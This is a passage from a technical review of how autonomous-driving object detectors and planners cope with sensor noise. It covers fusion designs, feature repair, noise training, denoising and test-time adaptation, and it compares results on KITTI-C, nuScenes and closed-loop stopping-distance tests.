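| LiDAR 25%, cameras 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| LiDAR 50% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

Training that leaves out only the LiDAR makes the detector too dependent on its cameras. Without the cameras, it scores 34.8, compared with 56.2 for the original BEVFusion.

The evidence on noise is weaker. On simulated night images with unchanged LiDAR data, Grace-BEV improves BEVFusion by 1.0 to 1.5 points, about as much as on clean data. In simulated heavy rain, which removes and displaces LiDAR points and degrades the images, the gain is 6.6 points. The router's weights are also a poor indicator of sensor health, since it gives the LiDAR-guided path 0.81 on clean data and still gives it 0.49 when there is no LiDAR data. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading these weights as a measure of reliability.

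### Repairing features in a frozen detector

All these methods train a new detector or retrain an existing one. The repair modules of Thai and colleagues leave the detector as it is and correct its features just before fusion. For camera features $C$, the correction is

$$C' = C + \gamma\,R(C)$$

where $R$ is a small network of three layers and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each feature channel. All scales start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only the repair modules, using the detector's ordinary loss on a mix of clean and corrupted data.

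The LiDAR module computes several alternative versions $B_e$ of the LiDAR features $B$, and adds a weighted sum of their differences from the original:

$$B' = B + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,(B_e - B)$$

The weights $w_e$ at each location depend on the features there. The modules need no label for the type or strength of the corruption while the vehicle is driving. In one probe, the camera correction grew from 4% of feature size on clean images to 16% under Gaussian noise.

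On KITTI-C, the two modules together raised the corrupted AP of Focals Conv-F from 73.65 to 77.01, while its clean AP went from 85.92 to 86.02. Because clean AP did not fall, the drop in RCE from 14.29% to 10.46% is a real improvement. The modules add about 0.1 million parameters to the detector's 47.5 million and raise its computing time from 43.5 to 47.0 milliseconds.

Very little of the improvement concerns sensor noise. Snow, rain and fog account for 82% of it, and the six kinds of noise together for 4%:

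| Noise | No repair | Camera module | LiDAR module | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR, Gaussian | 81.45 | 79.86 | 82.52 | 82.45 |
| LiDAR, uniform | 85.21 | 84.75 | 85.40 | 85.26 |
| LiDAR, impulse | 85.98 | 85.58 | 86.13 | 86.03 |
| Camera, Gaussian | 81.37 | 80.82 | 79.85 | 81.66 |
| Camera, uniform | 83.00 | 83.02 | 83.06 | 83.50 |
| Camera, impulse | 80.59 | 80.78 | 78.60 | 81.57 |

Using both modules raises AP by at most 1 point, and by 0.05 points under uniform and impulse LiDAR noise. Thai and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. Used alone, the camera module lowers AP under all three kinds of LiDAR noise, possibly because its training corrupted only the images, and the LiDAR module lowers it by 1.5 to 2 points under Gaussian and impulse camera noise.

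Focals Conv-F had little room to improve because noise lowered its score by only a few points. MVX-Net is more sensitive to camera noise, and the camera module added 4.8 points under Gaussian noise and 4.5 under impulse noise, compared with 0.7 on clean data. On MoME, the two modules together added 2.3 and 2.6 points under the same kinds of camera noise, but lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points under each kind of LiDAR noise and by 0.5 on clean data. Repairing features seems worthwhile when a detector has a clear weakness and the damaged features still contain useful information. It cannot replace a missing sensor. When MoME had no LiDAR input, adding the modules changed its mAP from 42.4 to 42.1.

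### Averaging features on MultiCorrupt

*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) simplifies fusion instead of adding experts or repair modules. It gives BEVFusion's camera and LiDAR features the same number of channels and averages them with equal weights. If a sensor is missing, the other sensor's features pass through alone. The rest of the network trains on three versions of every example: both sensors, LiDAR only and cameras only.

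The tests use five of MultiCorrupt's corruptions, at three severity levels each. The version that fuses features by plain averaging keeps 76.8% of its NDS on clean data, compared with 76.6% for UniBEV, another detector designed for missing sensors, and 74.9% for BEVFusion. Averaging also keeps a larger share than the more elaborate fusion methods tested.

Averaging the NDS under corruption directly changes the ranking. Taking the larger of the two values for each feature scores highest at 0.538, followed by a version with attention (0.536), plain averaging (0.532), BEVFusion (0.527) and UniBEV (0.525). The gaps are small, and the share of clean performance again favours detectors with a lower clean score.

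### A missing sensor and a noisy one

Only one of the five corruptions in that test, which MultiCorrupt calls motion blur, adds random errors to LiDAR points and images. Comparing it with a complete loss of LiDAR shows that the two kinds of robustness can come apart:

| Detector | mAP without LiDAR | NDS with random errors in both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 1.1 | 0.585 |
| SB-BEVFusion, averaging | 20.0 | 0.591 |
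| UniBEV | 35.0 | 0.537 |

UniBEV performs best when LiDAR is missing and worst when the sensor data contains random errors. A missing sensor is easy to recognise because it produces an empty point cloud or a black image, and the best response is to ignore it. A noisy sensor still provides some information, so the system has to weight it appropriately. SB-BEVFusion gives a noisy sensor a weight of one half, the same as a clean one.

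Noisy data is usually better than none. MambaFusion scores 62.5 with Gaussian LiDAR noise and about 50 without LiDAR. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, dirty lenses hurt MVX-Net slightly more than losing one of six cameras, but far less than losing five. Its mAP was 45.5 with dirty lenses, 47.8 without the front camera, and 17.5 with only the front camera working. These results do not support the paper's statement that all detectors did worse with dirty lenses than with missing images.

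MoME's mAP of 10.8 under LiDAR crosstalk is an exception. It reaches 42.4 with no LiDAR at all, so switching the LiDAR off would have nearly quadrupled the score. A software quirk may have caused this, but a router that has learned to detect only missing data would also be expected to fail this way. The repair modules raised the score only to 16.3.

A useful test would compare the fused detector with its single-sensor versions at every noise level. If either version does better, fusion is making detection worse at that level.

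Fusion helps least when both sensors degrade at once. In tests by Ding and colleagues, heavy position noise in the LiDAR data lowered BEVFusion's mAP by 10.9 points, and heavy motion blur in the camera images lowered it by 4.3. Both together lowered it by 17.7 points, more than the sum of the two. The pattern was the same in fog and snow. Night is easier because darkness makes the camera image noisier but doesn't change the LiDAR's range error.

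## Training with noise and adapting while driving

When noise affects every sensor, fusion has no clean input to use, so the detector itself has to tolerate the noise. Engineers can train it on noisy data, much as sensor dropout trains it on missing data, or build it on image features from a much larger model. They can also clean the input before detection or adjust the network while the vehicle drives.

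### Why noisy training data widens margins

Suppose a linear classifier should output $t = 1$ for a pedestrian and $t = -1$ for a post, and training minimises the squared error. If every training input $x$ receives fresh independent noise $n$ with standard deviation $s$, the average error becomes

$$E\left[(w\cdot(x+n)+b-t)^2\right] = (w\cdot x+b-t)^2 + s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The noise averages to zero, so only its variance affects the expected loss. Training with noise is therefore the same as training on clean data with a penalty on large weights. The probability that noise flips a prediction depends on $m/\lVert w\rVert$, the input's distance from the decision boundary. Smaller weights that give the same score $m$ increase this distance.

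For example, suppose each of 100 pixels averages 0.2 when a pedestrian is present. A classifier that gives one pixel a weight of 5 and a classifier that gives all 100 pixels a weight of 0.05 both output 1 on average, so clean training does not favor either one. At $s = 1$, the noise penalty is 25 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and noise flips the first classifier's decision in 42% of noisy copies and the second's in 2.3%. The same argument holds approximately for deep networks when the noise is weak, with the gradient in place of the weights.

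The penalty depends on the noise in the training data. A classifier trained on noise that is independent in each pixel can reduce its errors by averaging neighbouring pixels, but averaging helps much less against the correlated blotches in a processed camera image.

### How far the protection reaches

Wider margins around the training images do not guarantee wide margins around new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs with added noise of $s = 0.15$ on a scale from 0 to 1. It correctly classified 99.9% of the training images but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. An ordinary network reached 95% accuracy on clean images.

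Training at a single noise level also specialises the network to that level. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that when every training image contained noise of 0.05, the loss was lowest at a test noise just below 0.05, so the network did better on slightly noisy images than on clean ones. *Learning from Noise* (2025) reports a similar effect for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures. Detectors trained at one noise level did best near that level, while those trained at varied levels stayed stable over the whole range.

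Training with stronger noise usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) proposes adding noise only to a patch of each image, which leaves fine detail intact elsewhere, and reports gains on both clean and corrupted images.

Studies disagree on whether training with noise also helps against other corruptions. In the 2021 study, Gaussian training noise greatly improved accuracy under noise but lowered it under weather and digital corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that training noise of a well-chosen strength also helped against the non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. Varying the strength reduced this benefit, although it had helped the event cameras. The two image studies used different datasets, so the disagreement may come from the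 images or the noise strength. Neither study tested object detection in traffic.

Both benchmarks include Gaussian noise, so part of any gain comes from testing on the noise used in training. A stricter test would use a type of noise absent from training, for example by training on Gaussian and uniform noise and testing on impulse noise.

### Ordering LiDAR scans by sensitivity

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two LiDAR detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. They used six corruptions: missing points, extra points, Gaussian noise on the coordinates, random background clutter, rain and snow. They made one corrupted copy of each scan, always at severity 4 of 5.

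They then sorted the scans by how much corruption changed the detections. Seven pretrained detectors processed both versions of each scan, and Han and colleagues merged their outputs so that the ranking would depend less on any single detector. The sensitivity score is

$$u = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \Delta_{\text{box}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{miss}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{score}}$ is the average change in confidence, $\Delta_{\text{box}}$ is 1 minus the average overlap of matching boxes seen from above, and $\Delta_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of detections without a match. Suppose the clean scan gives four detections and the corrupted one gives three, all of which match. If confidence changes by 0.1 on average and the mean overlap is 0.8, then $u = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.425$. Training runs from the lowest $u$ to the highest, in the same order on every pass.

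The formula can give severe damage a lower score than mild damage. If corruption removes every detection, the first two terms count as zero and $u$ is only 0.5. A scan that keeps all its objects, with a confidence change of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.7, scores 0.6 and so comes later in training.

Han and colleagues also made the detectors smaller. For PointRCNN, they cut the layers to 70% of their width and sampled fewer points and neighbours. On KITTI, this reduced computing time from 48.0 to 38.5 milliseconds per scan and graphics memory from 408 to 188 megabytes. On ONCE, another driving dataset, the time fell from 669 to 500 milliseconds, which is still too slow for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second.

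The table compares the original detectors with the new ones. KITTI scores are AP at the moderate level, and ONCE scores are averages over three distance ranges:

| Detector and class | KITTI, clean | KITTI, corrupted | ONCE, clean | ONCE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, car | 80.65 → 80.04 | 61.03 → 64.35 | 43.78 → 43.47 | 25.02 → 32.20 |
| PointRCNN, pedestrian | 54.81 → 57.36 | 43.86 → 46.26 | 4.95 → 3.98 | 4.19 → 3.87 |
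| PointRCNN, cyclist | 71.09 → 69.50 | 47.94 → 52.81 | 26.41 → 23.95 | 16.45 → 19.90 |
| SECOND, car | 81.61 → 79.05 | 62.17 → 67.10 | 68.74 → 69.86 | 35.92 → 46.72 |
| SECOND, pedestrian | 51.15 → 45.01 | 36.89 → 37.70 | 27.64 → 28.92 | 16.64 → 18.46 |
| SECOND, cyclist | 66.74 → 66.05 | 45.25 → 48.50 | 52.50 → 53.87 | 29.62 → 35.50 |

AP under corruption rose in 11 of the 12 cases, with an average gain of 4.03 points across all 12. The exception was PointRCNN for pedestrians on ONCE, where AP fell from 4.19 to 3.87. That detector hardly found any pedestrians to begin with, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of corruption. Its RCE still improved from 15.4% to 2.8%, because its score on clean scans fell even more. SECOND's result for pedestrians on KITTI matters more in practice, because it lost 6.1 points on clean data and gained only 0.8 under corruption.

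Most of the improvement for cars comes simply from training on corrupted data. Plain retraining of the full-size detectors on the same mixture came within 0.74 points of the new method in all four car comparisons and beat it in both KITTI comparisons. Sensitivity order does seem to help when the network keeps its size. Full-size PointRCNN scored 64.9 on corrupted KITTI cars with random order and 67.1 with sensitivity order, so the ordering roughly offsets the accuracy lost by shrinking the network.

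The evidence on ordering is harder to interpret for pedestrians. The small PointRCNN scored 46.3 under corruption with the full method, 39.2 without ordering and 37.4 without the ensemble reference. Ordering without the ensemble was worse than no ordering, which suggests either that the reference is crucial or that results vary widely between training runs.

Training also cannot restore missing measurements. On ONCE, PointRCNN's gain for cars under corruption was 15.0 points within 30 metres but only 0.02 points beyond 50 metres.

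The test used the same six corruptions as the training, at the same severity, so it did not measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions. It also combined the results into a single score, so a four-point gain could come entirely from rain and snow, with no improvement on Gaussian range noise.

### Features from large image models

A detector might also gain robustness from a model trained on far more images. *RoboFusion* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on 11 million images to outline objects. It keeps only the part of SAM that turns an image into features and attaches it to Focals Conv. Other modules separate coarse from fine image features to suppress noise, and reweight the fused features.

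Before training the detector, they adapted SAM to driving. They corrupted KITTI and nuScenes images with simulated rain, snow, fog and strong sunlight at all five severities, hid 75% of each image, and trained it to reconstruct the clean image. They simulated these conditions with the same software used for the weather in KITTI-C.

This largely explains why simulated snow barely affects RoboFusion. In snow, Focals Conv scores 34.8, while the complete design scores 68.5 with the original SAM and 85.3 with the adapted SAM. In rain, the corresponding scores are 41.3, 59.1 and 86.5. General image features therefore help considerably, but a large part of the result comes from training on the same kinds of weather used in the test.

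The successor, RoboDistill, appeared in September 2026 in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. It adds distillation, which trains the LiDAR branch to imitate the image branch's class probabilities. The distillation is weighted by 1 minus the normalised entropy of those probabilities, so 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a weight of 0.64, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.14. This limits the harm when a corrupted image makes the image branch uncertain, but not when the branch is confidently wrong.

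The table separates noise from weather, with scores given as AP for cars on KITTI-C:

| Condition | Focals Conv | RoboFusion-L | RoboDistill-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.88 | 88.04 | 88.11 |
| LiDAR, Gaussian noise | 82.14 | 76.56 | 81.12 |
| LiDAR, uniform noise | 85.81 | 85.05 | 86.77 |
| LiDAR, impulse noise | 85.01 | 85.26 | 87.32 |
| Camera, Gaussian noise | 80.97 | 82.16 | 84.08 |
| Camera, uniform noise | 83.38 | 83.30 | 85.87 |
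| Camera, impulse noise | 80.83 | 83.51 | 85.81 |
| Mean of the six noise types | 83.0 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Mean of snow, rain and fog | 40.2 | 85.8 | 86.0 |

Another table in *RoboFusion* lists the detector's scores for LiDAR impulse noise and camera Gaussian noise in reverse, but this does not affect the mean. RoboFusion more than doubles the baseline's weather score but does no better than the baseline under noise, which its image pretraining did not include.

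Song and colleagues also report results by severity of Gaussian LiDAR noise. From the mildest level to the harshest, RoboFusion scores 85.4, 84.7, 81.4, 73.6 and 57.8, while LoGoNet scores 84.7, 82.5, 77.4, 47.3 and 17.3. Both detectors work almost normally at the mildest level, which is close to a real LiDAR's range error, and most of the loss comes from the two harshest levels.

RoboDistill does better under noise, but its pretraining covered every corruption type in the benchmark at all five severities, so its scores are not evidence of how it handles unfamiliar noise. Despite this training, it scores slightly below Focals Conv under Gaussian LiDAR noise. On nuScenes-C, adding the camera to its LiDAR branch raises mAP from 65.1 to 70.5 on clean data but only from 59.8 to 59.9 under that noise, so the better image features do not compensate for imprecise LiDAR points.

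The RoboDistill paper directly tests transfer between noise types, but the results are hard to interpret. It lists reconstruction losses, where lower is better. After pretraining with Gaussian camera noise, the loss is 73.0 on that noise and between 54 and 64 on all the others, which would mean the model does worst on the noise it was trained on. The numbers are probably scores where higher is better. In that case, they show specialisation instead of the broad transfer that the paper infers.

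These models are also slow. The large version of RoboDistill processes 3.0 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card, and the small version processes 5.8.

### Removing noise before detection

A denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy one, and an unchanged detector then processes the result. Developers usually judge denoisers by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which on a scale from 0 to 1 is

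$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared pixel error})$$

A higher PSNR means that pixels are closer to their true values on average. But a detector relies on particular edges and textures, which make up a small share of the pixels. A denoiser can raise the PSNR by smoothing a large road surface, even if it also erases the faint outline of a distant pedestrian. It can also leave artificial textures that were not in the detector's training data.

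*PERSTAT* (2026) shows this on vehicle cameras. Its training-free denoiser raised the PSNR under Gaussian noise from 16.1 to 23.5 decibels, which cuts the typical pixel error from 0.16 to 0.07. But detection mAP fell from 32.6% to 28.4%.

Unfamiliar noise causes similar failures. Under impulse noise, 9 of 14 learned denoisers preserved fewer of the decisions made on clean images than no denoising did, even though 8 of those 9 raised the PSNR. Two denoisers trained on Gaussian noise preserved 46% and 47% of decisions, compared with 52% without denoising. Three methods trained on mixed noise or several kinds of degradation never did worse than no denoising under either noise type.

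Results from other sensors also depend on the denoiser and the detector. In *AstroSURE* (2026), three denoisers raised the detection rate on simulated telescope images above the noisy frame's 80%, and a fourth lowered it. *Can Optical Denoising Clean Sonar Images?* (2025) tested nine denoisers with four detectors. On one dataset, eight of the nine clearly helped an older detector, SSD300, but on another the best of them raised its mAP by only 0.006.

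Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can repair heavier damage. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restored the camera image in ten such steps, found objects in it and used their outlines to fill in missing LiDAR points. Restoration alone raised Focals Conv's AP from 41.3 to 59.2 in simulated rain and from 44.6 to 69.9 in fog, but slowed it from 6.2 to 4.4 frames per second.

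On 442 frames of real fog, the complete system scored 31.9 and Focals Conv 4.3. SECOND, which uses only LiDAR and no restoration, scored 30.5, so most of the gain over Focals Conv was possible without a camera. Filling in points also carries a risk, because the network might add plausible points to an object that the image detector reported by mistake. He and colleagues tested only weather, so their results do not show whether diffusion helps against sensor noise.

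### Updating normalisation statistics on the road

Noise shifts the average and spread of a network's features away from the values stored in its normalisation layers. A vehicle can update these values without labels by mixing the stored mean $\mu_h$ with the mean $\mu_p$ of the current data:

$$\mu = (1-\phi)\,\mu_h + \phi\,\mu_p$$

The variance follows the same rule. If the stored mean is 0.5 and noise has raised the true mean to 0.9, one update with $\phi = 0.1$ moves the stored mean to 0.54, and ten updates move it to 0.76.

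The difficulty is that a vehicle processes one frame at a time. A frame has so many pixels that independent noise hardly affects its mean, but the scene does. A white lorry filling the view changes the features too, and the layer cannot tell this from a change in the sensor. Suppose the mean varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.3. If each new frame showed an independent scene, the choice of $\phi$ would have these effects:

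| $\phi$ | Error caused by scene content | Frames needed to halve an old error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 69 |

Successive frames of a drive show nearly the same scene, so the real errors would be larger. A small $\phi$ also makes the statistics adapt slowly. At ten frames per second and 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 96 metres in 69 frames, so statistics learned in a dark tunnel would still affect detection well beyond the exit.

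Liao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, tested several update methods on the camera detector BEVFormer with one frame per batch. The scores are NDS on corrupted nuScenes images:

| Method | Low light | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.321 | 0.480 |
| AdaBN | 0.077 | 0.133 |
| ReviseBN | 0.263 | 0.418 |
| TENT | 0.207 | 0.332 |
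| LearnableBN | 0.347 | 0.481 |

AdaBN, which replaces the stored statistics, destroyed most of the detector's ability to detect objects. Benz and colleagues improved an image classifier by using ReviseBN with 32 images, but with one frame, ReviseBN made detection worse in both conditions.

TENT adjusts the layers' scale and offset to make the predictions more confident, which can cause the network to drift. If noise makes a pedestrian look slightly more like a cyclist, with probabilities of 0.55 for cyclist and 0.45 for pedestrian, the update raises the cyclist probability. The next update starts from the altered network, so errors can build up without any label to correct them.

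Liao and colleagues designed LearnableBN to limit these problems. It learns a separate $\phi$ for each layer, starting at 0.00001, and adds a term that discourages extreme confidence. It adapts cautiously in a first phase and faster in a second, which uses only frames on which the two versions of the network agree closely. The method still lowered NDS slightly, from 0.491 to 0.484, on brightened images, where the detector needed little adaptation.

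The same paper has some of the few results on sensor noise that the detector had not trained on. They come from yet another dataset called KITTI-C, which applies 12 corruptions to images. The table gives AP for pedestrians with a lenient overlap threshold of 25%:

| Camera noise | No updates | Ordinary statistics update | LearnableBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.2 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Photon | 1.6 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
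| Impulse | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

Updating improves the detector from almost total failure to an AP of 10, which is still far too low to rely on. The ordinary update works here, perhaps because the network is different or the batches were larger than in the nuScenes tests, where similar methods collapsed.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Noise known beforehand | Computing time in the vehicle | Evidence on unfamiliar noise |
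|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | ordinary training labels | type and strength | unchanged | conflicting, from image classifiers |
| Sensitivity ordering | ordinary training labels | six corruptions | lower, because the detector is smaller | none |
| Large image models | ordinary training labels | the corruptions used in pretraining | three to six frames per second | no average gain for RoboFusion |
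| Denoising first | none for the detector | usually | from a simple filter to a diffusion model | often harmful |
| Updating statistics | none | no | extra updates during driving | large gains from near zero, but also collapse |

Only the last method, run-time updating, is meant for noise that nobody anticipated, and only it can damage a working detector during a drive. Sensor noise is easier to know in advance than weather, because engineers can measure a camera's read noise and gain, or a LiDAR's range error, on a parked vehicle and train with those values. Simple noise training, with noise added to RAW images and along the LiDAR beam, is therefore the natural first choice. Run-time updates could then cover what the measurements miss, such as changes when a sensor ages or overheats, provided the vehicle stores the original statistics and can restore them.

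## From perception errors to driving decisions

Researchers mostly judge methods for handling sensor noise by how much average precision (AP) they preserve. AP gives equal weight to a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and one 80 metres away, so a detector can lose several points without affecting the driving, while a loss of half a point can cause a collision. The outcome depends on the distance to the missed objects, the vehicle's speed and how long the error lasts.

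### Stopping distance

Vassilev and colleagues calculate the distance a vehicle needs to stop as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in kilometres per hour, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and $f = 0.75$ for dry asphalt, the vehicle needs 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres. On wet asphalt with $f = 0.25$, the braking distance triples and the total is 13.4 + 37.3 = 50.7 metres. The same formula gives these distances at other speeds:

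| Speed | Dry asphalt | Wet asphalt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 5.8 m | 8.6 m |
| 25 mph | 19.8 m | 37.1 m |
| 30 mph | 25.8 m | 50.7 m |
| 60 mph | 76.5 m | 176 m |

The harm from a given loss of average precision (AP) depends on the vehicle's speed. Suppose noise makes a detector miss every pedestrian more than 60 metres away. At 30 mph on a dry road, this does no harm because the vehicle can still stop with more than 30 metres to spare. At 60 mph, the vehicle would still be travelling at about 35 mph when it hit a pedestrian it had first detected at 60 metres.

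How long a perception error lasts also matters. At 30 mph and ten frames per second, a vehicle travels 1.3 metres during one missed frame, and a tracker usually fills in the missing detection. But if the detector first finds a pedestrian half a second after the last moment when the vehicle could have stopped in time, the vehicle hits her at about 22 mph.

### The NIST stop-sign study

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, turned the formula into a test for perception. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors process its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. At each distance from the sign, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The car passes if the mean reaches 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance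 of the sign, here 25.55 metres, and stays above that level from then on.

The first series of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion. The second added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and more obstacles, including graffiti and altered signs. Neither series varied camera noise.

With a clear view in good weather, the mean passed 0.75 well before the car reached the stopping distance, and the spread between detectors narrowed as the car approached. Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects of the five weather variables. YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog increased at every degree of occlusion, and its results varied most in thick fog with the sun below the horizon.

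The paper describes eight failures in detail:

| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it stays above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance hides part of the sign | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
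| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Same altered sign, sun 10° below the horizon | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Same altered sign, fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

If a car recognises the sign at 13.6 metres and takes 1 second to react, it reaches the sign just as it starts to brake. The ambulance alone was enough to cause this failure, and rain or darkness delayed recognition by only another metre or two. Vassilev and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with the altered sign at low sun to glare, but a sun below the horizon cannot shine into the camera, and recognition confidence at the stopping distance was no lower than by day.

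These eight cases show what can go wrong but not how often, since the paper gives no count of scenarios that passed. The test is also too lenient in rain, where it still uses the stopping distance for a dry road. Even on a dry road, the formula assumes a deceleration of 7.2 m/s², which is close to full braking. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car would have to recognise the sign from 43 metres away.

Two drives with a real car, in which a person partly hid the sign, showed similar problems. At 10 mph, the mean confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell suddenly from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance. At 25 mph, the mean confidence was about zero at the stopping distance and did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres. A human was driving both times, so neither failure put anyone at risk.

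### Disagreement between detectors as a measure of uncertainty

In the 25 mph drive, the spread between the detectors was almost zero at the moment of greatest danger, because all five had missed the sign. A small spread is unavoidable in such a case. For confidences between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ cannot exceed

$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

When the detectors' mean score is 0, the standard deviation must be 0 too. The standard deviation adds information only when the mean is neither very low nor very high. For example, if four detectors report 0.95 and the fifth reports nothing, counted as 0, the mean is 0.76. That passes the test, but the standard deviation of 0.38 shows that one detector missed the sign.

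Detectors can also agree because they share a weakness. All five were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and all five process the same camera image, so noise in that image can cause errors in all of them at once. Disagreement may not reflect uncertainty either, because one design may tend to give lower confidences than another. The 0.20 cut-off adds artificial disagreement, since a drop in confidence from 0.21 to 0.19 is counted as a drop to zero.

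Vassilev and colleagues call the spread a heuristic proxy for uncertainty and treat a low spread with a low mean as a sign that the detectors have failed together, so a large spread is a useful warning but a small one does not prove safety. Measuring uncertainty due to sensor noise would require running each detector on many noisy copies of the same image.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The stop-sign test measures only whether the system recognizes the sign. To find out how noise affects driving, testers have to include the planner, which they can do in two ways.

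In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data, and testers compare its planned path with the one the recorded driver took. The planner's decisions don't change the recording, so if noise makes the planner steer 20 centimetres to the left, the next frame still shows the view from the recorded car's position.

In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the vehicle along the planned path and generates the next measurements from its new position. A 20-centimetre error may then grow until the vehicle leaves its lane, or the planner may correct it. An open-loop test omits this feedback, so it can make noise look either less or more harmful than it is.

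Open-loop tests can also give good scores to planners that ignore their cameras, because a vehicle's current speed and direction often predict its next few seconds well enough. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which planners did almost as well on nuScenes when testers blanked out the images. A planner that ignores its cameras would appear highly robust to camera noise, but it could not react to a pedestrian.

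### Range noise in a closed loop

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested noise in a closed loop. They trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in a simulator that recreates recorded traffic. The policies receive 120 LiDAR-like readings with a range of 50 metres, the vehicle's state and its route. They are penalised 2 points for each time step with a collision and 2 points for each time step off the road.

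Researchers compared a standard method called CPO with a modified version. In the modified version, a second network predicts how many steps remain until the next collision or departure from the road, and the policy receives this prediction together with the original readings. Both versions drove through 500 scenarios at each level of Gaussian noise. The cost of ordinary CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, while that of the modified version stayed below 3 at every level.

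The predicted number of steps is a meta-feature, so this result is evidence about whether meta-features reduce sensitivity to noise. Both policies received equally noisy readings, and the second network had no cleaner source of information. At a noise level of 0.1, with readings scaled from 0 to 1, its prediction also made the steering and acceleration commands much less variable.

But even on clean data, the policy with the prediction had a lower cost (1.52 against 2.00) and reached its destination in fewer scenarios (82% against 88%), so some of its advantage under noise may come from more cautious driving. The policies also receive simple distance readings and do not have to classify objects.

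The noise was also very strong. If a reading of 1 stands for 50 metres, a noise level of 0.01 is an error of half a metre, about 25 times the random error that Ouster specifies for its OS1 LiDAR between 20 and 50 metres. The test shows that a learned policy can fail badly when its measurements become noisy, but not that ordinary LiDAR noise would cause such a failure.

### Noise in a planner that explains itself

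Some newer planners are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into both a path and a written explanation. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, in an open loop on 1,996 recorded drives. The model plans 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. On clean images, these positions were on average 2.00 metres from the recorded path.

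They then altered the images in eight ways and compared each new plan with the plan for the clean images:

| Change to the images | Added error | Explanation changed | Plan changed by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 10 grey levels | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Gaussian noise, 30 grey levels | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Gaussian noise, 50 grey levels | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
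| Gaussian noise, 70 grey levels | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Darkened to 40% | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightened to 160% | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

The strongest noise did the most harm, but it was also extreme. By the same rough conversion as for KITTI-C, noise of 10 grey levels out of 255 corresponds to about 40 electrons in a mid-grey pixel, and noise of 70 to about 3 electrons. The weakest noise is thus already typical of a dark road at night, and the error it added was too small to distinguish from chance.

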